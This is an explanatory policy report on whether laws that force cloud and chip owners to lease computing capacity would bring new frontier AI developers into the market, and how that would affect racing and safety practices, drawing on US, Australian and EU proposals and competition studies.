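# Effects of mandated compute access on frontier AI competition and safety

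## What a compute access mandate is and which effects are in dispute

A compute access mandate is a law that requires the companies that own most AI computing capacity to supply it to other developers on regulated terms. The idea comes from competition policy, where legislators have long put similar duties on railroads and telephone networks. No one has yet applied it to training the most capable AI models. Supporters expect a mandate to bring new developers into a field led by a few companies. Others fear that more competitors would make developers more reckless, and the companies that own the chips have their own reasons to doubt that a mandate would achieve much.

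### Compute and what developers do with it

Compute is short for computing power, the capacity to perform the enormous number of calculations that modern AI requires. In practice it means thousands of specialised chips in one data centre, with the cabling, cooling and electricity to keep them working. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Somebody who shares a dataset or an algorithm still has it afterwards, but two developers cannot use the same chip at the same moment, and its owner can turn either of them away. So unless there is idle capacity, a duty to share compute takes it from one user to give it to another.

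Developers use compute to train models and to run them. In training, they feed large amounts of text, images or code through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions improve. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a language model learning that "Jack" is more likely to be followed by "and Jill" than by "and Heather". Training the largest models takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The chips have to work as a single machine, and developers usually want them in one place because sending data between distant buildings slows training. Running the finished model, called inference, uses those weights to answer requests. Each answer needs only a small group of chips, and the developer can run many copies of the model in many places.

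A mandate that opened up only inference capacity would help companies sell existing models but would do little for anyone who wanted to train a new one. Access to one training cluster would not be enough either. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the other half for research and training. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A newcomer that leased one cluster for one run would therefore still need compute for experiments beforehand and for serving customers afterwards.

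Narechania and Sitaraman sort the AI supply chain into four layers: hardware, cloud, models and applications. They describe ChatGPT as an application that uses a model, GPT-4. GPT-4 runs on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which uses chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. An access mandate applies to the cloud layer and is intended to change the model layer. It doesn't directly affect hardware, so when chips are scarce it can change who uses them but can't increase the supply.

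### Why developers rent from their rivals

Hyperscalers are the few companies with very large fleets of data centres. The five biggest (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Frontier developers, the organisations that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, mostly do not own the compute they use unless they belong to a larger company that does. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

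| Developer | Compute in use, millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) | Its parent's |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) | Mostly its parent's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 (0.6–0.7) | Mostly its parent's |

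Rapid growth probably explains much of the renting. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A young company growing that fast would have struggled to finance data centres, let alone finish them in time, whereas the hyperscalers already had the money and the buildings.

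According to Epoch AI, hyperscalers rent their chips to outside customers, supply them to their own AI laboratories, and use them to run their own products, such as search features and the systems that choose advertisements. Epoch AI cannot tell which of these uses is the largest. An outside developer that asks for a cluster is therefore often competing for chips with its supplier's own AI laboratory and products.

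Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, published in October 2026, shows how entangled an AI developer can be with its compute suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent compute to Anthropic, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that they might "prioritize their own compute needs". They might also learn about Anthropic's business from its orders. All three are also investors in Anthropic, use its models and sell them to others. According to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026), 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, so a dispute with either over chips would also be a dispute with a shareholder and a main sales channel.

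*How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) treats this overlap of roles as a general defect of the cloud market and a source of conflicts of interest. That seems to describe the incentives correctly, but the evidence of harm is weaker, because a prospectus lists what could go wrong and Anthropic's growth does not suggest that its suppliers have deprived it of compute. Anthropic is also arranging an alternative to these suppliers through a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, under which it has begun leasing data centres that outside partners will run on its behalf.

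### What the law would require

Suppose a cloud company owns a cluster of 100,000 chips and has an AI division that trains its own models. A start-up that wants to train a competing model asks to lease the cluster for four months. Today the company can refuse, offer a date next year, or quote a price that nobody would pay. Under an access mandate, it would have to lease the cluster to the start-up, and the rules would set the price and the start-up's priority.

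Ramzanali, in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, divides a rule of this kind into a duty to serve, which requires a provider to accept every customer on reasonable terms, and a nondiscrimination duty, which forbids it to give some customers, including its own divisions, a better deal than others. Each duty is weak without the other, because a provider could accept a start-up but put it at the back of the queue, or treat all outsiders alike by refusing to serve any of them. Ramzanali would have Congress go further and require structural separation, which would force Amazon, Microsoft and Google to divest their cloud businesses. That would remove the motive to favour an in-house laboratory, whereas an access mandate restricts how providers can act on that motive.

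A narrower argument for the same duty rests on public subsidy. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* notes that American railroads built private empires on public land grants and loans, and concludes that publicly financed AI infrastructure should be open to all on fair terms. On that reasoning, a company that builds with its own money might have no such duty.

Some AI companies already lease compute to rivals without a mandate. SpaceX, which trains its own models through SpaceXAI, agreed between May and October 2026 to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, as Forlini reports. A mandate therefore matters only for deals that owners would otherwise refuse or undermine. Anthropic may need little help because several suppliers are competing for its business. A start-up with no revenue may need more, but owners may have ordinary commercial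 reasons to turn it down, such as doubt that it can pay.

### Three predictions and how they connect

People who argue about access mandates make three predictions, often together. The first is entry, meaning that more companies would become frontier developers. The second is racing, meaning that developers would cut safety effort or testing time to reach a capability before competitors do. The third is that safety practices would spread, with more developers testing their models for dangerous capabilities and publishing a safety framework, a set of rules for those tests and for what happens if a model fails them.

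Each of these effects depends on the ones before it, and much of the confusion comes from arguing about the later ones as if the earlier ones were certain. A mandate can cause racing by adding competitors only if owners hand over usable clusters, lack of compute was what kept newcomers out, and at least one newcomer then trains a model good enough to worry the leaders.

Price gives a second route, and it stays open even when nobody enters. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use, so regulated terms could make their compute cheaper or quicker to get. They could then train larger models or train more often, and rivals would have to respond. In rough form:

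change in racing = (probability of entry × effect of an extra competitor) + effect of cheaper compute

Separating entry effects from price effects matters because a study that only counted new companies could miss most of a mandate's effect on testing. In a hypothetical case, a mandate has a one-in-five chance of producing one more frontier developer, whose arrival would cut pre-release testing by ten days for every model. The expected loss through entry is two days. If cheaper compute also led existing developers to drop three days of testing, the price effect would be larger than the entry effect. But lower prices could instead increase testing, because safety tests also require compute and a developer that pays less for it could test more.

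Safety practices can also spread in more than one way. New developers might copy those of established ones, which again depends on new developers entering the market. Alternatively, the law could require leases to include safety conditions, which would bind existing companies that took capacity under the mandate even if no new developers entered. These conditions would not bind Google DeepMind, which trains on its parent's chips, unless the law also covered compute that a company supplies to itself.

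All three predictions can come true at once. The start-up in the example might get its cluster on condition that it publishes a safety framework, and then publish one. Its model might cut the leader's advantage from nine months to four, and the leader might reduce its own testing to stay ahead. More developers would then have safety frameworks, but the most capable model would have had less scrutiny. Whether the mandate appeared to improve safety would depend on whether one counted frameworks or days of testing.

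They can also conflict. Strict safety conditions raise the cost of entry, perhaps enough to prevent it. A plain duty to serve every eligible customer stops a provider from turning away one it thinks careless, unless the law makes safety part of eligibility. Ramzanali's package pairs neutrality rules with know-your-customer rules, which require providers to verify who their customers are, but verifying a customer's identity doesn't show whether it tests its models properly.

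### Who expects what

The prediction that new companies would enter the market comes mainly from antimonopoly scholars, who want to regulate market structure in advance rather than rely on lawsuits after the harm. Ramzanali is one of them, and Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* argues along similar lines. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that when one company spans several layers of the supply chain, fewer firms survive in the layers below it, and that access and interoperability rules remove the bottleneck. Most of the new activity they have in mind is in applications. They are much more guarded about models, because training costs so much that the number of foundation models, the large general models on which applications are built, "may be quite limited", and perhaps should be for efficiency. Their case for access rules is much stronger for companies that use models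 than for companies that would train them at the frontier.

Concern about racing comes mainly from AI governance researchers, partly through formal models in which competitors trade safety for speed. Researchers in the same field also supply much of the hope for safety practice, because they see compute as something a regulator can find, measure and withhold. Sastry and colleagues list ways to use compute to monitor AI development, redistribute it within and across countries, steer resources towards beneficial projects and enforce rules against reckless ones. They warn of dangers including concentration of power, and say they disagree among themselves about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable. Such disagreement is unsurprising, since people who fear concentration of power will want the opposite from a mandate to those who fear a race.

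Cloud companies, and economists sympathetic to them, tend to doubt the first link. If compute is not what keeps newcomers out, a mandate adds regulatory burdens with little benefit, and it may discourage owners from building. CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from a Brussels think tank that does not speak for the industry, offers some support for caution. It accepts that the hyperscalers have very strong positions, but says the supply of compute to AI firms should be analysed separately from the rest of the cloud market. It also suggests that smaller clouds may find more room to serve developers as work shifts from large-scale training towards inference and fine-tuning (adapting an existing model to a particular use). That is a fair point about most AI companies, but it applies less to a start-up that needs 100,000 chips in one place.

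The chain sets the order for assessing any proposed mandate. The first step is to specify the obligation, because a duty that covers inference and a duty that covers training clusters lead to different forecasts. The second is to test whether lack of compute is what keeps developers out, and the third is to forecast how many would enter. The fourth is to estimate the effect on safety effort, separately for extra competitors and for cheaper compute. The terms of access come last, because legislators can choose them well only once they know which of these effects they need to offset.

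## Specifying the obligation: who must serve whom, with what and at what price

A law that requires "access to compute" might give a start-up a working training cluster, or a university department a few weeks on a handful of chips. The result depends on which providers the law covers, who can claim access, what product they get, what they pay, and who goes first when capacity runs short. The start-up in the earlier example, which wants 100,000 chips for four months, needs favorable terms on all five.

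### Five choices that define a mandate

Legislators could apply the obligation to every company that sells cloud services, only the largest, or only those that also train their own models. Deciding how to treat compute that companies build for their own use is harder. A law limited to commercial clouds could miss much of the capacity that Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI use.

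Eligibility can be open to everyone or restricted to a class such as domestic start-ups, academic researchers or charities. Restrictions limit providers' costs, but they work poorly for frontier training. A company that can use 100,000 chips has probably raised billions of dollars, so a rule written for small businesses would exclude it at about the time it became a serious competitor.

The product matters at least as much. Single chips, rented by the hour, are enough for small experiments and for serving a modest number of users. A frontier training run needs a contiguous cluster, with all the chips networked in one place. If the duty were badly drafted, a provider could comply by supplying 100,000 chips in small lots across twenty cities, which would give the start-up almost nothing it could use for such a run. In a managed service, the provider runs the software and the customer supplies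 the data. This is convenient for adapting an existing model but leaves a developer little freedom to try a new training method.

The rule must also specify a price. Suppose the list price is $2.50 per chip-hour (an invented figure) and the provider's biggest customer has negotiated 40% off. The start-up's lease of 288 million chip-hours would cost $720 million under a rule that guarantees the list price, but $432 million under one that guarantees the best price any customer gets. A regulator could instead set a price based on the provider's costs, as telecom regulators did, or the law could require a discount for a favoured class of user.

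Legislators would have to decide who gets priority when demand exceeds supply, which for AI chips is much of the time. A queue favours companies that signed early, and an auction favours the richest. Cutting every order by the same proportion treats customers alike but slows their training. With 60,000 chips, the start-up's four-month run would take nearly seven months, even if training speed fell only in proportion to the number of chips. Legislators would also have to decide whether a new claimant can displace a customer that already has a contract. If it can't, the mandate would cover only idle capacity and capacity not yet built or sold, and some of the largest contracts run to 2029.

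### What each form of mandate would change

A duty to serve would stop a provider from turning away a start-up for being a competitor, but it would not increase the supply of chips. A railway that had to carry every farmer's grain could take whatever didn't fit the following week, but a training cluster stays with one customer for months, so a provider with full data centres could still put the start-up on a waiting list. The duty's value to a frontier developer therefore depends largely on the delivery date.

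A nondiscrimination duty would entitle the start-up only to the terms that comparable customers get. If the provider leases large clusters to Anthropic, the start-up can demand the same chips on the same terms, as long as a court or regulator agrees that the two companies are in the same position. The provider could reasonably argue that they aren't, because Anthropic has billions of dollars in revenue and signs multi-year contracts, while the start-up might go bankrupt within months. The duty would therefore probably be most useful to established developers that rent from a rival, because they most resemble the provider's favoured customers. This makes it more likely to affect racing by changing what existing developers pay for compute than by helping new ones enter.

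Capacity reservation avoids the problem of comparison by setting chips aside in advance. Its effect then depends on how the administrator divides them. A provider with the equivalent of two million H100 chips that had to reserve 5% would set aside 100,000. Split evenly among 500 institutions, the reserve would give each of them 200 chips, enough for useful research but far too few to train a frontier model. Giving all 100,000 to one developer as a single cluster would support a large training run, but most governments would find it hard to justify favoring one company. Even that cluster would be only a sixth of what Epoch AI estimated SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

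If structural separation forced Alphabet to sell its cloud business, the new company would have no laboratory of its own to favour, and Google DeepMind would have to rent its compute. But the new company would also have every reason to lease to the customers that pay the most and are least likely to default. Those customers are the existing frontier developers, which would now include a DeepMind backed by Alphabet's money. The new company would consider a start-up's request more fairly, but might well still refuse it.

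Data portability, the right to move one's data to another provider cheaply and in a usable format, helps a developer that has another provider to move to. The developer could train on one company's cluster, then take its datasets and saved copies of the model to a cheaper cloud and serve customers from there. It could also negotiate better terms when renewing its lease. But portability does not entitle a developer to a cluster, so it does not help a company that has never managed to lease one.

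### The Vanderbilt bill

*How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali's September 2025 blueprint for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, ends with a sample bill covering any company that sells infrastructure as a service (rented processors, storage and networks for running customers' own software) or platform as a service (similar, but with programming tools added). The neutrality rules exclude finished software sold over the internet, such as office applications, because that market is less concentrated. Ramzanali sets no minimum size for a covered provider, reasoning that small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and that new entrants should meet the same standards.

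The blueprint leaves out private clouds, where companies use their own computing infrastructure. Ramzanali acknowledges that the policies would therefore not end vertical integration where a developer relies on in-house compute, and gives Meta's data centres as the example.

Combined with the bill's structural separation rule, that exemption would give companies with private compute a good reason not to lease it, even though the bill is intended to open up compute. Twelve months after enactment, a covered provider could no longer own, control or have a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops or sells AI models. SpaceX leases compute to Anthropic and trains its own models, so it would apparently have to give up one or the other. Meta could keep its laboratory as long as it leased compute to nobody.

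However, a deal like SpaceX's might not count. The bill borrows its definition of cloud computing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which describes a shared pool of resources that a provider can supply rapidly and with "minimal management effort". Renting a few hundred chips through a website fits that description, but frontier developers depend on multi-year leases of entire data centres, negotiated by lawyers and built to order, which fit it much less well. Anyone adapting the bill to frontier training would need to change the definition first.

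The separation clause could also cut off a source of funding for new developers. "Beneficial interest" covers access to competitively sensitive information and any ability to affect strategic decisions, so it could include large minority investments. According to the blueprint, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft nearly $14 billion in OpenAI. A new developer seeking similar funding for its first cluster would have to find investors that aren't cloud providers.

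The neutrality section, section 102, would matter more from day to day. It forbids a provider to discriminate among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service. The users it protects explicitly include the provider's own businesses, companies it has invested in and its partners, so an outsider could point to the terms that an in-house laboratory receives. The section then bans a list of particular practices, of which these bear most directly on AI developers:

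- committed-spend and other volume discounts, under which a customer pays less because it promises to buy more;
- cloud credits and free trials;
- priority for affiliated businesses when supply is short;
- fees for moving data out;
- the use of non-public information about customers' activity for any purpose other than running or improving the cloud service.

The ban on discounts would narrow the gap between the $720 million bill and the $432 million one, but nobody can be sure where the single price would settle. If it settled in between, the start-up would pay less than before and the largest developers would pay more, contrary to the usual expectation that a mandate makes compute cheaper for everybody who rents it. The ban might also make data centres harder to finance, because customers' promises to buy for several years help persuade owners to build.

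Cloud credits are a harder case because the bill would abolish them, though they are often the easiest compute for a young company to get. Ramzanali, drawing on the French competition authority, objects that credits reach customers just as they are making long-term technical choices, and that smaller clouds cannot match them. This objection is persuasive for a software company that will stay with its first provider for a decade, but less so for a would-be frontier developer, which will outgrow any credits within months and has to negotiate a large lease anyway.

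The blueprint cites a Federal Trade Commission finding that one hyperscaler gave a large AI partner priority over a start-up in the supply of scarce chips. The blueprint's outline of the law would ban priority for "preferred customers" in general, but the clause in the sample bill covers only customers that the provider owns, has invested in or has a partnership with. A big customer with no such tie could still come first, unless a smaller one could show that the two were similarly situated, a phrase the bill doesn't define.

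The outline and the bill also differ in a way that matters for safety. The outline protects customers "seeking lawful and reasonable use", so a provider could argue that training a dangerous model without testing it is unreasonable. Section 102 of the bill omits those words. A provider that wanted to refuse a careless developer would instead have to argue that careless and careful developers are not similarly situated. The bill's know-your-customer section would only help the provider identify certain foreign customers.

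The bill also lacks a separate duty to serve, which Ramzanali considers half of a neutrality rule. Section 102 prohibits only unequal treatment, and it requires providers to publish their policies on denying service, which implies that they can sometimes deny it. If structural separation had already removed the provider's in-house laboratory, a start-up claiming unequal treatment would also have lost its most useful comparison.

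The Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce the obligation, and injured customers could sue for three times their losses. No agency would allocate chips or set a price. Triple damages might deter a provider, but a start-up that needs a cluster in March gains little from winning a judgment two years later. It could ask for a preliminary injunction if it could show an immediate danger of irreparable loss. Only the government would have a clear right to go first in a shortage, because Ramzanali's plan to designate the cloud as critical infrastructure would let it use emergency production powers to allocate capacity for defence.

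### The Open Markets proposal

The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* makes similar complaints but proposes a more demanding regime. It would treat the cloud as a utility, like electricity, with its own regulator. Providers would have to be open to "all comers on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms", which is a duty to serve as well as a ban on unequal treatment. The regulator would also audit and stress-test providers. As in the Vanderbilt plan, the dominant technology companies would have to divest their cloud businesses.

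The regulator is probably the most valuable part for the start-up. A standing body could rule on a refused lease in weeks, set a delivery date and decide what price is fair, whereas the Vanderbilt bill leaves those disputes to agencies and courts that act after the event. The regulator would also have to choose between frontier developers when there aren't enough chips for all of them, which nobody has done before. Besides the duty, the Open Markets Institute would have governments buy less from the three largest providers and pay for some computing capacity for researchers, non-profits, start-ups and others that the market serves badly, without trying to replace private clouds.

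### Australia's plan for compute on favourable terms

Australia's government has included a form of compute access in official policy, so far without legal force. *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), dated 23 March, sets out five expectations for anyone building or expanding a large data centre in the country. Most concern matters such as energy, water and jobs, but the fifth includes an expectation that large providers offer compute "on favourable terms" to the country's start-ups, researchers, non-profit organisations and innovative small businesses. This applies to hyperscalers and to neoclouds, the newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

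The document specifies who should provide compute and who should benefit, but it sets no share of capacity, price or order of priority, and it doesn't distinguish access to a cluster from access to a few chips. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the framework creates no new legal obligations. The incentive to comply is priority in the Australian Government's regulatory assessments, which will go to proposals that closely fit the expectations. Energy-intensive projects that don't fit them won't receive it.

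Official descriptions have sometimes sounded firmer, or narrower, than the text. Senator Tim Ayres, the responsible minister, described an expectation that hyperscalers would make compute available to start-ups "seeking to create Australian AI". Hickin (2026), who runs the government's National AI Centre, wrote in *Australia's expectations for data centres* of "requiring" big operators to open access, and added that industry had indicated its support. That support is not very surprising, since the commitment has no quantity attached. A provider could plausibly meet it with cloud credits, which most providers already offer and the Vanderbilt bill would ban. Ramzanali regards cheap compute for start-ups as bait, while the Australian government regards it as a contribution that providers owe the country, so a legislator who borrowed from both would have to choose between these views.

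The government then moved towards binding rules. According to *From Principles to Power Points* (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese signalled in a speech on 15 July that access to the Australian market would come with conditions. Telecompaper's *Australian government to introduce mandatory national standards for AI data centres* reported that a single set of mandatory standards would replace the March expectations. It listed site selection, electricity, water and effects on the grid as subjects. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin gave a similar list, and neither list included compute access. But in August MLex's *Australia set to require data centers to power local AI development* reported a plan to require hyperscalers to provide compute on favourable terms to local start-ups, researchers and other organisations.

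The consultation followed in September. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a paper from the prime minister's department, separates requirements for large data centres from conditions for AI training. One training condition is to invest in local capability, skills, research and innovation, and a compute duty would fit most naturally there. The duty might then apply only to companies that train models in Australia, and not to data centres that only run them.

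In November a parliamentary committee recommended a different form of mandate, which would reserve computing capacity for domestic use and place conditions on companies that train advanced models in the country, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. A reservation would be a firmer promise than "favourable terms" because someone would have to specify the amount of capacity. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported on 24 November that none of the committee's recommendations was law and that they were now before the federal government. So at the end of 2026 Australia had a non-binding expectation, a reported plan to make it compulsory and a recommendation to reserve capacity, but no law required providers to lease chips to anyone.

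Even a binding version would probably do little to help new developers reach the frontier. The beneficiaries are small organisations and researchers, and the United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that Australia cannot build frontier models without the necessary concentration of compute, talent and capital. The plan treats foreign frontier developers mainly as companies on which Australia can place conditions. Hardly anyone in Canberra seems to be trying to create a rival to them, so it would be unfair to judge the policy a failure if none appeared.

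### What the European Union requires

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud Markets* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that they are the first cloud services to fall under the law. Neither had met its numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU. Users are hard to count when most customers are companies on enterprise contracts. The Commission relied instead on a year-long investigation, which found that many businesses depend on the two services and that proprietary technical features make them hard to leave. The Commission did not designate Google Cloud.

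The two companies have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Kirkwood identifies two duties that apply directly. Article 6(6) bars a gatekeeper from restricting users' ability to switch between software and services they access through its platform. Article 6(9) requires continuous, real-time data portability. Few of the other articles were written for cloud services, and a separate investigation into whether the law can deal with cloud markets is still open.

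Neither article would oblige Amazon or Microsoft to lease training capacity. Article 6(12) of the Digital Markets Act requires fair and non-discriminatory access, but only to app stores, search engines and social networks. A European start-up could use the new switching and portability duties to move its training data out of AWS more easily, but they would give it no claim if AWS then declined to lease it 100,000 chips or offered them only in 2029. The designation is significant for cloud regulation, but it is not evidence about mandated access to compute.

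The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act addresses a different concern, that Europe has too few data centres. The Commission announced the measure in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, with the goal of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. More capacity could shorten the wait for everyone, but a new data centre would count towards the target even if its owner used it only for its own models or rented all of it to one American company. A start-up would have a right to that capacity only if the law also required owners to provide access and specified the product and the price.

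### Compute and finished models

Some policies that promise access to AI cover finished models rather than compute. The customer sends requests to the model and pays for the answers, while the developer usually keeps the weights and decides what the customer may do. This access can be enough to build a medical or legal application, but it doesn't let the customer train a competing model from scratch.

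Cloud companies also affect this kind of access, because they choose which models to offer through their own services. *How to Regulate the Cloud* found in August 2025 that each leading model was natively available only on clouds whose owners had a financial stake in its developer. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, was available on Azure, and Google's Gemini Pro on Google's own cloud. A rule against such arrangements would help application companies reach more models but would not increase the supply of training clusters.

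Access to compute is easily confused with access to models. Hickin discusses the Australian compute expectation under a heading about better access to AI tools, and the United States Studies Centre criticises Australia for treating data centres on its soil as sovereignty when the models inside them depend on the United States. A provider could also benefit from the confusion by offering start-ups cheap requests to an existing model and describing that as compute on favourable terms. A mandate meant to bring in new frontier developers can prevent this with one line that defines the product as processors on which the customer can run any software. The definition of infrastructure as a service that the Vanderbilt bill borrows already includes that condition.

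## Checking whether access to compute is what keeps developers out

An access mandate can bring in new frontier developers only if compute owners turn away companies that could use a large cluster, or charge them more than it costs to supply one. A start-up that can't afford a cluster gains nothing from a right to buy one at the going rate, and a mandate can't end a shortage of chips. It therefore matters why would-be frontier developers lack compute. This is hard to find out because providers tend to tell them that there is no capacity until next year, whatever the reason.

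### How to tell refusal from shortage and lack of money

A capable developer here means one with the researchers, data and engineering experience to turn a cluster into a competitive model. A developer without these would waste the chips. The cost of supplying a capable developer includes risk as well as electricity and hardware. If a start-up might go bankrupt two months into a four-month lease, the provider can reasonably ask for a deposit or a higher price. A mandate is aimed at premiums that risk doesn't explain and at refusals made because the start-up competes with the provider's own models.

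The possible causes look the same from outside, but they would lead to different answers if a start-up offered to pay in full upfront, or if it asked for compute again when chips were plentiful.

| Why the start-up has no cluster | If it offered full payment in advance | If chips became plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks money | The provider would accept | It would still have no cluster, unless prices fell a long way |
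| Chips are short | It might move up the queue, and another customer would wait | It would get the cluster |
| It competes with the provider | The provider would still refuse | The provider would still refuse, while serving similar customers that don't compete with it |

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a developer lacks compute because of a shortage, a lack of money, or a provider's refusal to supply a rival. A shortage raises prices, so some developers who seem to lack money are really kept out by the shortage. During a shortage, a provider that wants to refuse a rival can also give its full data centres as the reason. The best time to look for refusals motivated by rivalry is therefore when providers have spare capacity.

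### Who is in a position to refuse

According to Epoch AI, the five largest hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Because the total grew over that period, the five must have acquired more than 71% of the compute added. Epoch AI's count covers chips from only five manufacturers and misses some owners. It also converts everything into H100 equivalents using the chips' rated speed, which is only a rough guide to how useful they are for a given job.

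Ownership shows which companies could refuse a start-up, but not whether any of them do. Five owners that compete for tenants are much less of an obstacle than one owner with 71%, because a developer that Google turns down can ask Oracle, which doesn't sell foundation models of its own. But Meta has mostly kept its chips for itself, and few owners can have 100,000 chips free in one place at any given time, so a developer planning a frontier training run probably has well under five real alternatives.

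Cloud market shares point the same way. CERRE estimates that the three largest providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) hold about 75% of the public cloud market and host almost all new AI projects on it. The second figure includes projects of every size, most of them far from the frontier.

### What the competition studies found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished its investigation of the cloud market in July 2025 and concluded that competition was not working well (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). It found that Amazon's AWS and Microsoft each had roughly 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The two companies were to face further investigations into whether they have "strategic market status", which would let the CMA write conduct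 rules specific to each company.

Those figures and the EU's gatekeeper designations reflect the position of banks, retailers and government departments as much as that of AI companies. A bank that has run its systems on AWS for ten years is tied to it in a way that a new developer isn't. High switching costs are a good reason to regulate the cloud, but they are weak evidence that someone is keeping frontier developers out.

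The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) addresses the question more directly. It examined the deals that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had made with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the cloud companies shares in the developers, claims on their revenue, and rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The FTC staff thought such deals might affect access to compute and engineers, make it harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to change supplier, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lack.

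The most useful part of the inquiry is the internal documents, which the staff had the power to demand. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs quotes one in which a cloud provider's employee complained that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers", whose steep discounts were "driving hoarding behavior". (GPUs are the kind of chip that most AI developers use.) The same inquiry produced the finding Ramzanali cites, that a hyperscaler put a large AI partner ahead of a start-up. This finding is the closest thing to direct evidence for a mandate, though the hyperscaler may have put the partner first because of its size.

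The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the report, according to a note by the law firm Troutman (2025).

CERRE's Zach Meyers and Marc Bourreau looked at many of the same facts and were less worried. They concluded that hyperscalers' influence on AI competition had so far been positive on balance, because renting lets a developer start without buying chips. They also found limited evidence that partners had lost their freedom. OpenAI, for example, has close ties to Microsoft but signed an $11.9 billion deal with CoreWeave, a smaller provider. CERRE members including Amazon, Microsoft, and the French and Belgian telecom regulators supported the paper, but CERRE says none of them is responsible for its contents.

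The sharpest disagreement is over cloud credits and discounts. Ramzanali would ban both. Meyers and Bourreau see them as normal competition that lowers developers' costs, and would worry only about terms that tie a developer to one supplier, such as a very high minimum spend. The hoarding complaint suggests that discounts can do harm even without such terms. If a big customer gets chips cheaply enough to keep some idle, the discount worsens the shortage for everyone else.

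Meyers and Bourreau also reproduce CMA data on which clouds 13 AI developers used. Eight used at least two, and of the five that used only one, two had chosen Oracle or CoreWeave. This is decent evidence that developers with compute can choose among providers. It can't show whether anyone was refused, because a company that failed to get a cluster would not be on the list. None of the three bodies tried to count capable developers that asked for a frontier-scale cluster and were turned away, so a legislator who cites any of them on that point is overstating their findings.

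### The shortage of 2026 and how it eased

Chips were in short supply for most of 2026. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in *硅谷AI现状*, an article about AI in Silicon Valley on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. That spring, San Francisco Compute, which finds spare capacity and rents it out, was collecting servers from old chicken houses in rural America.

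Companies that own compute were short of it too. Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) report in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer, then cut the compute of one of his teams in favour of another project. Shazeer left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. If Google was rationing chips among its own best people, an outsider's long wait for chips doesn't prove that the owner was hostile.

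Small companies, which were used to renting chips as they needed them, had it worse. According to 华尔街见闻, some providers wanted contracts of several years and up to 30% of the money in advance, and some asked start-ups to find a guarantor. These terms are better explained by start-ups' lack of money, and doubts about whether they could pay, than by rivalry, although providers could insist on them only because other customers wanted the chips.

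Anthropic's experience is the best evidence on how compute owners treat rivals. SpaceX, which has its own frontier laboratory, chose to supply Anthropic, a direct competitor, for enough money. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced in May that the company was taking all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX was training a competing model, Grok 5, at its other site, Colossus II, according to a passage of its stock-market filing reproduced in Willison (2026). It leased part of that site to Anthropic as well. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

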